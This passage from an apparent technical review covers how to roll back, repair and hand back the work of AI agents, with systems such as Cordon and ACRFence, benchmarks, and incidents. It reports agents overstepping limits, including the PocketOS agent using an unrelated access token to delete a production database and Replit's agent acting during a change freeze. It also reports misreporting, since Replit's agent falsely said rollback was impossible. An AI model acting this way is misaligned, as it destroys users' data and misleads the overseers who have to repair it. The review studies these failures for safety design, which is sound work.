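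Bindschaedler (2026), in *Rebooting Microreboot*, takes a similar approach to agents that repair online services. The agents can propose only seven kinds of action, such as restarting a service or limiting its traffic, and each has a defined compensating action. A small trusted program carries out the actions. If a compensating action fails, the program logs the failure and alerts the operators rather than trying to compensate again, which could go on indefinitely. It also blocks irreversible actions unless an operator approves them separately. In simulation, these restrictions cut the share of cases in which the agent caused harm from 77% to 4%.

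RAC also reports a failed compensation to the user. In the published algorithm, the rollback then stops, so any earlier actions it hasn't reached remain in place. More worryingly, RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensation for it, which could include a tool that sends emails, since a sent email has no opposite. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because many harmless actions, such as printing text to a screen, also have no opposite, and treating each one as an error would make the system unusable.

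RAC also reverses everything the agent has done, not just the steps that a failure affects. In the refund job, a permanent failure on customer 121 could make it charge 120 customers £40 each and leave in place 100 emails confirming refunds. A developer could mark the email as a point of no return to prevent this, but RAC would need a new rule to act on the mark.

### Holding outside effects until a final check

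A task is easier to reverse if none of its effects have reached the outside world. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that sits between an agent and its tools and delays the permanent effects of a task. Changes to files go into a private copy, which the agent sees as if it were real. Messages, payments and other outside effects go into an outbox. When the agent has finished, the system checks the whole task, then releases everything or discards it.

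The condition for committing a task T is:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Cordon may commit the task only if three conditions hold. The task must satisfy the constraints Cₜ, which are the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at the time of the check. (This C is unrelated to compensations.) All outside effects E must still be in the outbox, and all local writes W and deletions D must still be reversible. These conditions are necessary for a commit but don't force one.

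Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a password-like key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the message may leak the key. Cordon tracks which results the agent used to produce the message, so it can trace the message back to the log.

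Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows with risks of this kind. Without protection, the agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Imitations of existing defences, such as checks on individual tools, prevented it in 14, missed it in 26 and detected it too late in five. Cordon prevented it in all 45. The researchers designed the workflows around the failures that Cordon targets, so this result mainly shows that Cordon works as intended.

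Cordon added a moderate delay when every flagged action in the test was approved. The average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6, or 22.7% longer. When risky actions were rejected, tasks took 7.5% less time than without Cordon, because many ended early. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

An outbox would also help with handbacks, although the tests didn't measure them. If the refund agent had stopped before the commit, the person would have inherited 120 prepared refunds and 100 draft emails, and no money would have gone out. They could then have released, changed or discarded the batch.

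An outbox doesn't suit every task. An agent can't use the result of an action that hasn't happened yet, so it would have to write "we have refunded you £40" before knowing whether the refund would work. Some tasks would need several commits, and the task could stop partway after any of them. The release can also fail halfway, so Cordon records which effects it has sent and doesn't resend one unless there is evidence that the first attempt didn't go through. If a crash interrupts a command and leaves an incomplete record, a person has to review it. Cordon also can't protect against effects it doesn't detect, such as those of an unsupported plug-in.

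### What a restored agent forgets

Many agent programs save checkpoints, copies of the agent's state that a person or the harness can restore. This works well inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, because the files and running programs can be restored along with the conversation. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called CRAB raised the rate of correct recoveries from 8% to 100% by aligning its checkpoints with the agent's turns.

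Restoring a checkpoint can cause an agent to repeat an action that has already taken effect outside the sandbox. Suppose an agent transfers $500 to Bob and then crashes while waiting for a receipt. The harness restores the checkpoint from just before the transfer. The money has gone, but the agent's conversation no longer contains the transfer, so the agent makes it again.

An idempotency key should prevent this, because the bank would recognise the repeated request. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ACRFence* why it often doesn't. Ordinary software that restarts from a saved point can resend the same request, but a model writes its request afresh and may generate a different reference number. This can happen even at the setting that minimises randomness, because tiny rounding differences in the processors can change the model's output. The bank then processes the requests as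 two separate payments, and Bob receives $1,000.

Zheng and colleagues reproduced the problem in a simulated bank, using Claude Code with the open model Qwen3-32B. All ten trials that restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate transfer, and none of the ten trials without a restore did. This is a small test with a fairly weak model. A better agent might look for an earlier transfer before paying, as the strongest models often did in Li's experiments, but only if it suspected there had been one. If the harness had created the key from the job and the recipient, the bank would have recognised the second request as a repeat.

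Zheng and colleagues also collected problem reports for 12 agent frameworks and found none that guaranteed each tool call would take effect exactly once. Users described repeated emails and charges. In the coding program Cursor, undoing one agent's work could also revert changes by unrelated agents. Google warns in the documentation for ADK, its toolkit for building agents, that rewinding a session can't undo effects on outside systems.

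Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy, ACRFence, which keeps a log of irreversible actions outside the agent's restored memory. When a restored agent makes a call, a second model checks it against the log, comparing details that show intent, such as the recipient and the amount, and ignoring those that naturally vary, such as reference numbers and times. If the call matches an old one, ACRFence returns the recorded result without repeating the action. If the call differs in substance, ACRFence blocks it and shows the earlier entry. The agent can then continue only on an explicitly new branch, which marks the call as a second action rather than a repeat.

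In the refund job, someone might rewind the agent to the beginning to improve the emails' wording. Without a log, the agent would start again with customer 1 and could pay out another £4,800. With ACRFence, it would receive the 120 recorded results before making any new payments. The reworded emails to the first 100 customers would probably count as different actions, so someone would have to decide whether those customers should get a second message.

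Zheng and colleagues haven't built or tested ACRFence. The model that makes the comparison could make mistakes, especially when a company intends to make two identical payments. The log won't contain a result that never arrived, so an action with an unknown outcome still needs to be checked with the service.

Other systems let a restored agent keep some of what it learned. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's conversation and environment together but keeps a memory of earlier attempts. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent can request a rollback, then returns to the earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. A lesson such as "the second approach was too slow" may improve the next attempt, but it can't replace a list of the payments already made.

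### How common rollback is

Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one session to the next. Only 27, about 6%, offered any way to roll back, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it.

The 27 include systems that correct a stored fact, compensate for a half-finished task or reverse an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues believe the last group is much smaller than the total suggests. The survey also covers selected research, much of it about memory, rather than products in use. A paper on how agents remember conversations is unlikely to include a refund procedure, so the 6% probably understates how often tools for payments or deployments offer some way to undo an action.

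According to the survey, the systems that can roll back an agent's work are usually separate from those that store its long-term memory. Someone who restores the files after a failed task may therefore also need to correct the agent's notes, or the next session could start from a record that lists the abandoned work as done.

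## Recorded incidents and tests of repair

Researchers have tested most recovery methods on simulated services, where somebody knows the true state of every system. In a real incident, the person taking over may not know what was lost or what can still be recovered. People or organisations close to four real incidents have described them in detail.

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. In July 2025, Replit's agent, which creates programs for users who chat with it, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses.

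The other two cases involve no AI agent, but their records describe the repairs more fully. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American securities regulator, covers a faulty software deployment that cost a broker over $460 million in August 2012. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* covers an October 2025 outage of Amazon's database service.

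| | PocketOS | Replit | Knight Capital | DynamoDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work under way | A routine task in a test copy of the system | Building an app, during a freeze on changes | Sending share orders to market through newly installed code | Routine updates to the service's network addresses |
| How people took over | The founder learned of the deletion afterwards | Lemkin learned of the deletion afterwards | Staff tried to fix the system while it ran | The automation could no longer apply updates |
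| What the automation reported | When asked, the rules it had broken | That it had deleted the data and that rollback was impossible | 97 emails naming an error, before trading began | Failed connections, which engineers traced to their source in 50 minutes |
| What was lost | Three months of bookings and sign-ups | Records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies | Over $460 million | Access to DynamoDB, then to many other services |
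| What came back | All the data | The data | Control of the system, but not the money | All the services |
| Who repaired it | Railway, the hosting company | Lemkin, using Replit's rollback | Knight's staff | Amazon's engineers |
| Time taken | About two days | Probably a day or less | 45 minutes to stop the orders | 2 hours 37 minutes for the original fault, 14½ hours for most services |

### Whether the damage was still going on

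At PocketOS and Replit, people learned of the deletions only after they were complete. The PocketOS deletion was a single request that took nine seconds. Both agents had unfinished work, so these were handbacks in a loose sense, but stopping the agents faster would have saved nothing. Recovery then depended on whether a copy existed and who could access it.

The DynamoDB outage was a true handback. The automation got stuck midway through a task, and people had to finish the work by hand. At Knight, senior staff saw an unusual volume of trades when the market opened, but the system never returned control to them. It kept trading for 45 minutes while they worked on it.

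Once the damage is complete, the person can take time to check what remains and should avoid overwriting it. But if the damage is still growing, they should stop it before looking for the cause. Knight's eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the orders continued.

### Two databases that came back

The fullest account of the PocketOS case comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database, which was hosted by Railway.

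When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a model asked to explain itself afterwards will usually produce a plausible story. The agent also described deleting a volume as irreversible, which turned out to be wrong.

Crane had good reason to believe it too. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and the newest copy he could reach was three months old. He restored that copy and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails as people arrived to collect cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

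Recovery was possible because Railway keeps separate copies off-site in case of events such as a data-centre failure. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explained that the deletion had also made the customer's own backups "look unavailable" on screen. It is unclear from the company's statements which copy it used. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

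Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes from the time they made contact, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. But the deletion happened on Friday afternoon, and Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Crane said he had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes and received a short reply. Most of the two days therefore seems to have been spent reaching someone who could find and restore the right copy.

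The delay also created more work. Recent customers were missing from the three-month-old copy, although Stripe was still billing them. Restoring Friday's database would bring those customers back, but any bookings entered over the weekend would exist only in the older, patched copy. Whoever restores the lost data in such a case has to merge the two versions or lose the later entries. Abdelwahab doesn't explain how PocketOS handled this.

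The Replit agent ran a database command after Lemkin had told it to make no more changes without permission. The agent then wrongly assured him that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every earlier version. The rollback worked when he tried it, according to his posts, which are reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025).

Replit's documentation, which The Stack quoted, listed database changes among the things a rollback restores. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. Lemkin called the agent's answer a lie, but the missing documents are probably enough to explain it, since an agent without information about a feature can easily produce a confident guess. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the answer if he had known then what he had since learned.

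The same documentation also listed the AI conversation among the things a rollback restores to an earlier state. A rollback may therefore remove the best description of what happened, so a person should save the agent's record of the incident first.

In both cases the deletion looked irreversible to the customer, but somebody could still reverse it. So it is worth reading the provider's documentation and asking its staff before treating data as lost. Staff can also be too pessimistic. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume and asked on the company's forum for any snapshot. An employee replied in the thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made through Railway's website.

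It is unclear who or what deleted that volume. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps disaster copies whether or not a customer sets up backups, so the data may have been recoverable. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to deletions made through its API.

### A rollback that made things worse

To prepare for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight installed new code on its order router, a system of eight servers that splits up customers' orders and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a disused function called Power Peg. Orders for the new programme carried a flag, a yes-or-no marker, that Knight had once used to switch Power Peg on.

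When the programme began on 1 August, the eighth server started running the old function, Power Peg. Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades years earlier without retesting the function, so Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was full and kept sending more orders. From 212 customer orders, the router produced over 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Power Peg then started on those servers too. The response added to the damage, as the first inputs of Air France 447's crew did.

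Undoing the latest change is normally a sensible first guess, but it failed here because the change had two parts, the code on the servers and the flag on incoming orders, and the staff reversed only one.

| Code on the server | Flagged orders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old | None, as before 1 August | Normal trading |
| New | Arriving | Normal trading |
| Old | Arriving | Uncontrolled trading |

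The staff presumably hoped to return to July's working system. Instead they gave seven more servers the one combination that failed.

Reversing only part of a software agent's half-finished deployment can also cause failures. Suppose an agent renames a database column, updates the program that uses it and then stops with the program misbehaving. Restoring only the old program would fail, even though it looks safe, because the old program uses the column's old name. The person needs to know everything that changed together before reversing any part of it.

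Knight had at least two better options. Staff could have copied the new code to the eighth server, which would probably have worked because the other seven had handled the orders correctly, but they would first have had to find the cause. They could also have disconnected the router from the market without diagnosing the problem. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for staff to follow in such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

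Useful evidence also existed before the failure. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the market opened at 9:30. Someone who inherits a failing system should therefore check messages from before the failure as well as after it.

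### Twelve more hours after the first repair

Computers find an online service by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which works like an address book. DynamoDB's addresses change often, so Amazon automated the updates. One program writes plans that list the addresses to use. Three copies of a second program, called the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that one can fail without stopping the others. The fault developed in four steps:

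1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Another Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The delayed Enactor, relying on its outdated check, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The other Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now in use.

The deletion emptied the address record for DynamoDB in Amazon's Northern Virginia region. It also left the automation in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could apply another plan. A software agent can make a similar mistake if it checks a file, waits an hour for approval and then overwrites it without checking again.

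Engineers found the source 50 minutes after the outage began. They restored the address records at 2:25 a.m., 2 hours and 37 minutes after the outage began. The whole event lasted about 14½ hours, so more than 80% of it came after they had repaired the original fault.

Much of the delay came from the system that starts new virtual servers. It uses DynamoDB to keep a temporary claim, called a lease, on each physical machine. Many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew them, but there were so many that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this. After trying several measures, engineers limited incoming requests and restarted selected machines, which cleared the queues. The leases were restored by 5:28 a.m.

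That released a backlog of network updates, which took until 10:36 a.m. to clear. Meanwhile, some new servers went into service before their network settings arrived. Health checks then failed on equipment that was working, and the automation removed it from service. Engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. and turned it back on after the servers recovered.

Two of these choices would help in much smaller incidents. The engineers limited new work so that the system could finish existing work, and they switched off automation that was responding badly to an unusual state. Amazon later disabled the address automation worldwide until it could correct the fault. AWS's summary gives precise times and causes, but it doesn't describe the measures that failed before 4:14 a.m. Those details would have helped anyone facing a similar collapse.

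### Why these cases are not typical

Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views. A developer who restores a backup in five minutes has little reason to write about it, and a reporter has even less. Public reports can therefore greatly overstate the share of deletions that cause serious loss. Suppose agents cause 1,000 accidental deletions. People repair 980 of them within an hour, and the other 20 take longer and cause serious loss. If the press covers one in 490 of the quick repairs and half of the serious losses, it will report two quick repairs and ten serious losses. Serious losses will then make up 83% of the reported cases, when their true share is 2%.

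The AI Incident Database, the source of Perez's 1,213 incidents, has the same bias. Its PocketOS entry links to three reports. The older cases are also unusual. Knight's repair is on record because a regulator investigated it, and Amazon's because the outage affected so many customers.

Companies that sell protection against such failures naturally choose to retell the ones their products could have prevented. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, opens with agents wiping databases and presents a new version of the database software Prisma as the remedy. Abdelwahab's account of PocketOS recommends Railway's own agent and tools. The facts may well be right in both.

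The recoveries at PocketOS and Replit are also weak evidence that deleted data usually comes back. Publicity may have helped Crane get the attention of Railway's chief executive, while the customer who lost a volume earlier that month received a standard answer on a forum. People who never recover their data may also not report the loss, especially if they lacked backups.

### Agents that repair harmful states

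Controlled tests avoid some of these problems. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how agents should repair harm on a computer and built a set of test tasks called BackBench. They first asked what people want from a repair. A model generated 775 scenarios of harm caused by an agent, with possible recovery plans. Twenty people with programming skills compared pairs of plans and explained their choices. From these responses, the researchers drew eight qualities to measure, including speed, focus, thoroughness and the avoidance of new harm.

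Another 230 people then rated pairs of plans on these qualities and chose the plan they would want the agent to follow, producing 1,130 judgments. Each extra point on a five-point scale raised the odds of choosing a plan by about 29% for speed and 28% for focus, but lowered them by about 27% for comprehensiveness. The other five qualities, including the likelihood of success, had no clear effect.

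People must still care whether a repair works, despite this result. Each person rated the plans on all eight qualities and chose between the plans in the same sitting, and a plan that seems comprehensive may also seem likely to succeed. A statistical model can't reliably separate the effects of ratings that overlap like this. The result does suggest that people dislike long plans when something has just gone wrong.

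People also disagreed a lot. For 130 pairs, two people made the choice independently, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, 0.15 means agreement on about 57 or 58 pairs in 100. Li and colleagues interpret this as a real difference in values, which is plausible, but hurried or confused raters would produce the same figure. Either way, an agent can't infer what a particular person wants from the average preference.

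Focus and likely success mattered more in technical settings such as cloud computing, while communication and user choice mattered more in scenarios about mental health support or account access.

BackBench has 50 tasks on a virtual desktop, divided among loss of access, financial harm, damaged data, deliberate misuse and security. The agent is allowed 15 steps in half of the tasks and 50 in the rest. In one task, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. To repair this well, the agent must delete the message, check who can still open the file, share it in the right channel and explain the mistake.

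The researchers compared three versions of an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The basic version started the repair immediately. The other two each generated ten recovery plans and followed the one judged best. GPT-4.1 judged the plans in one version, using the list of eight qualities, and a small model trained on the 1,130 judgments did so in the other. Thirty people watched videos of the repairs and picked the better of each pair.

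| Comparison | Estimated share of choices for the first version |
|---|---|
| Trained model's plan against the basic agent | 67% |
| GPT-4.1's plan against the basic agent | 61% |
| Trained model's plan against GPT-4.1's plan | 57% |

Choosing among plans clearly helped, especially within 15 steps. The evidence that learning people's preferences helped is weaker, because the difference between the two planning versions was within the margin of error and an AI judge ranked them in the opposite order. The study also didn't test a version that followed one of the ten plans at random, so some of the gain may come just from having a plan.

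These percentages don't show how often a repair succeeded, because one of the two repairs being compared wins even when both are poor. Li and colleagues report no overall success rate and no comparison with human repair. Raters were also told to choose the faster agent when two repairs had the same outcome, which favoured speed. The prompt for generating plans told the agent that it couldn't send emails, so the tests largely left out writing to the people affected, a common form of compensation.

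BackBench's most important limitation as evidence on whether an agent should repair its own work is that the agent it tests never made the mistake. The researchers set up the damaged computer and described the harm to the agent, so it started with accurate information, which the PocketOS agent lacked when it deleted the volume. BackBench is closer to a test of a new agent that a person has briefed well.

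Preferring fast, targeted repairs can also be a mistake. Removing the new code at Knight was one such repair, and it worsened the problem. Acting quickly is safer when containing damage, such as by disconnecting a server, than when deleting or replacing something.

### Agents whose instructions change midway

A repair often begins when a person interrupts an agent and corrects it. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called InterruptBench to test how well agents respond. They took 165 tasks on websites such as an online shop, a forum and a map service, and split each into an incomplete or incorrect first request and a later message that added a requirement, corrected an error or withdrew a detail. By default, the later message arrived after 60% of the number of steps the agent had taken when given only the first request.

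The six models were three versions of Claude from late 2025 and three open-weight models, which anyone can download. After a message added a requirement, success rates ranged from about 23% for Mistral Large 3 to 55% for Claude Opus 4.5. Agents that adapted usually did so within about ten actions, and further actions helped little.

In one failure, an agent accepted a correction without acting on it. It had been asked to compare walking and driving times to a university, and partway through the user added that the journey should start from a place called Randyland. The agent left the old starting point in the map's form and reported times for the wrong journey. A successful agent changed the form and recalculated the route before answering. Someone who corrects an agent should therefore check the system it is working on, since a reply acknowledging the correction doesn't show that anything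 has changed.

Several corrections in a row usually helped, because each one supplied missing information. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 5% of these tasks with no interruption, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved from 5% to 21% over the first two and gained nothing from the third. In the 165 tasks with an added requirement, the message ruined only one to five runs that would otherwise have succeeded, depending on the model.

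It is hard to tell from the success rates how much the interruptions alone mattered. The comparison runs never received the missing information, so they don't show how often the same models would have succeeded with complete instructions from the start. Some of these web tasks are also difficult even without an interruption, and current models are considerably stronger than the ones tested.

InterruptBench doesn't test whether agents can undo what they have already done. Zou and colleagues designed the interruptions so that earlier progress stayed valid. A "retraction" only removes a detail from the request, such as the colour in a search for shoes, and never requires the agent to cancel an order it has already placed. An agent that struggles to update a form seems unlikely to be better at tracing and reversing everything that followed from the old instruction, but the benchmark can't confirm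 this.

### Who should carry out the repair

An agent can speed up repair work by going through thousands of log entries in minutes, comparing them with a payment service's records and drafting a plan. In the refund job, which involved 200 customers, that could save hours.

The strongest reason for caution is that the mistaken belief that led an agent to cause damage may also spoil its repair. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly discusses a July 2025 case in which Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, deleted the files of a user who was just trying it out. The agent's picture of the files no longer matched the actual files. After reading the transcript, Vanlightly doubted that such an agent should attempt a repair. Abdelwahab likewise writes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make things worse, but gives no figures. Railway also had an interest in drawing attention to the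 agent's part in the incident.

People can make the same error, as Knight's staff did when they removed the working code, so handing the repair to a person isn't enough. Whoever does the repair needs to check the system's state against a source that doesn't depend on the earlier assumption. For example, the PocketOS agent could have looked up which environments used the volume, and Knight's staff could have compared the code on all eight servers.

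Who repairs the work should depend on why the agent stopped. If a server failure or a spending limit ended the run, there is no reason to think the agent misunderstood its task, and it can usually continue once someone has found out whether any uncertain actions took effect. If the agent deleted the wrong data or misread the request, it should lose its ability to make changes. A new agent with read-only access can then investigate using the services' own records and check the first agent's explanation against them.

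A new agent starts without the old conversation, but it may run on the same model and make the same wrong guess. It should therefore need a person's approval to delete data, overwrite it or move money. Before approving a restoration, the person should also save a copy of the damaged system. At PocketOS, such a copy would have preserved the weekend's bookings while Friday's database was restored.

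Sometimes neither the agent nor its user can carry out the repair. In the PocketOS case, only Railway could reach its off-site copies. In such cases the user can help most by sending the provider an accurate report with the exact volume, the time of the deletion and a list of anything written since.

Neither BackBench nor InterruptBench tests this division of work. A direct test would give the same damaged systems to the agent that caused the damage, to a fresh agent with only the logs, and to an experienced operator. It would measure how much each restored, how long each took and how much new damage each caused. For now, the case for a fresh repairer rests mainly on reasoning and a handful of incidents.

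## Handing back before the irreversible step

If the PocketOS agent had asked before deleting the database, the founder could have taken all afternoon to answer and the data would still have been there.

An agent should hand back while every state the system may reach during the person's delay is still recoverable. A state is recoverable if the people in charge can still restore the system or compensate adequately for what has happened. If the agent stops in state s and the person responds after a delay D, the condition is

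Reach(s, D) ⊆ Rec,

where Reach(s, D) is the set of states the system may pass through in that time and Rec is the set of recoverable states. Before each step, the harness would check that the condition will still hold afterwards.

The condition has to account for what happens after the agent stops, because the world may keep changing. An unsent email stays as it is, so the agent can safely stop at any point before sending it. If a disk is filling up, the last safe moment to stop comes earlier, because the disk keeps filling until the person responds. The situation on Flight 447 also kept changing, and the captain may have come back too late to save the plane.

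### Switching while the backup can still cope

The idea comes from control engineering. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers use a high-performance controller that is too complex to verify. A monitor switches to a simpler, well-understood controller before the complex one can take the system outside the conditions the simpler one can handle. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

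The monitor can't wait until the system reaches the edge of safety. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper of the same name, compares this to a car, which can't avoid a wall if it brakes just before hitting it.

Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, give an exact rule for when a monitor should switch from a complex controller to a simple one. A state is recoverable if the simple controller could take over there and keep the system safe indefinitely. The monitor checks the system at fixed intervals and switches if the complex controller could bring the system to an unsafe state before the next check, or leave it in an unrecoverable state at that check. If the system starts in a recoverable state, it will be in one at every later check, so it stays safe. The proof assumes an accurate model and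 reliable hardware.

One of their examples is a water tank whose level rises by one unit a minute while the pump runs, and by one more unit as the pump shuts down. Suppose the tank overflows above 10 and the monitor checks the level every minute. At level 8, the pump can run for another minute, because stopping it at 9 leaves the tank exactly full. Above 8, the monitor has to shut the pump off immediately. If the pump has to be stopped by a person who takes three minutes to get there, the monitor has to call them as soon as a check finds the level above 5.

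The Simplex rule can be applied to handbacks, but without its proof of safety. A person is a much less dependable backup than a verified controller, since they may be asleep or not know what to do. Software agents also rarely have a model from which anyone could calculate every reachable state.

### Learning when to turn back

A system can also learn to predict which actions it won't be able to undo. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots with two policies, or rules for choosing actions. The robot uses the forward policy to attempt the task and the reset policy to try to return to its starting position. Before the robot carries out a forward action, the program estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards. If the estimate, Q_reset(s, a), is below a threshold Q_min, the program blocks the action and switches to the reset policy. In the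 simplest case, Q_reset is the probability that the reset will succeed.

In a small grid world with squares that the agent could enter but never leave, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without increasing the steps the agent needed to solve the task. In the real world, a person would have to do these resets by hand. In a harder test, a simulated running robot that could fall off a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets as with ordinary training and ended up performing better.

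The weakness is that the program learns what it can undo partly by failing to undo things. Early in training, the reset policy misses some dangerous states. Eysenbach and colleagues reduce this problem by training several estimates and, in the most cautious version, aborting if any one of them is too low. An agent working on a live database shouldn't learn this way, so somebody needs to test its rollback on a copy first. Replit's agent wrongly treated rollback as impossible, but it would be worse for an agent to rely on a rollback that doesn't work.

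Most office tasks are also supposed to have lasting effects. The refund agent's payment, for example, should remain in place after the task ends. For such tasks, it is useful to ask before each step whether someone could still correct a mistake.

### How long an undo window needs to be

Suppose an action can be undone for a time W, the person responds after a delay D, and the repair takes R. Recovery requires

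D + R ≤ W.

If D follows an exponential distribution with mean m, which gives many short delays and a few long ones, the chance of recovery is

P = 1 − e^(−(W − R)/m), for W greater than R.

With a mean delay of 10 minutes, this gives:

| Undo window | Repair time | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0 | 5% |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 39% |
| 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 92% |
| 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 99.6% |

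Some email programs let the sender recall a message for 30 seconds. That is long enough for someone who notices a typo just after pressing "send", but nearly useless when an agent sends the message and a person has to notice the mistake. Railway's 48-hour window for restoring deleted volumes would leave time for a long repair even after a day's delay.

The formula assumes that the window and the person's delay start at the same time. If the agent takes 10 minutes to notice its mistake, the 92% falls to 78%. The formula also assumes that the repair time is fixed and that a repair always works if it finishes within the window.

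The assumption about delays is probably the least realistic, because people aren't always at work. If a quarter of handbacks happen at night, when nobody looks for eight hours, the chance of recovery with a 30-minute window drops from 92% to about 69%, and a 60-minute window raises it only to 75%. A company with this problem would do better to have the agent ask before acting. The undo window doesn't start until the agent acts, so if nothing changes while it waits, an answer the next morning works as well as an immediate one.

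### What asking first can guarantee

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical result on how well asking for help can work when an agent starts with no knowledge of its environment and some mistakes are permanent. Its "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing distinguishes them in advance, so an agent that must learn by trying things can't be safe.

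Their agent can therefore ask a mentor, who replies with the action they would take in the current state. The result depends mainly on these assumptions:

- The agent can observe the whole state.
- The mentor follows a fixed rule that belongs to a known class of limited complexity.
- Advice carries over to similar states. If m(s) is the mentor's action in state s and μ(s, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there, then |μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖. The loss from using advice given in another state s′ is at most proportional to the distance between the two states.
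- The agent can measure exactly how far its current state is from states in which it has asked before.

At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent follows the proposal if the mentor has recommended the same action in a state within a set distance of the current one. Otherwise it asks the mentor what to do and follows the answer. It also asks occasionally in familiar states so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

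Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's total shortfall in reward compared with the mentor and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps. Over a long run, the agent therefore does nearly as well per step as the mentor and rarely asks for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) had dealt only with avoiding catastrophe and did not require the agent to do anything useful.

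It can take a very long time for questions to become rare, though. If it takes n numbers to describe a state, both quantities grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, an agent would ask about 32,000 questions in a million steps when n is 1, and about 530,000 when n is 10. Describing an agent's working environment would take far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an open problem. This matters because an agent may act without asking, as the PocketOS agent did when it deleted the volume.

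The guarantee depends on the agent getting the answer before it acts. In many standard models of learning, the answer comes afterwards, which is fine if the next attempt starts afresh. In "Heaven or Hell", an agent that got the answer afterwards would learn only where it had ended up.

The guarantee also depends on a mentor who can handle the states the agent reaches. The proof compares the agent with the mentor and doesn't assume that the mentor is good. If the agent asks for help in a state that the mentor doesn't know how to get out of, it can match the mentor perfectly and still fail. In the model, nothing changes until the mentor replies. With a real person, the timing condition would also need to hold while the agent waits.

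### Arranging the task so that the question comes in time

The simplest practical method is to have the agent prepare everything and carry out the irreversible part last. It can write the 200 emails as drafts, or do a dry run that lists the rows a command would delete. Cordon's outbox, described earlier, does this automatically for a whole task.

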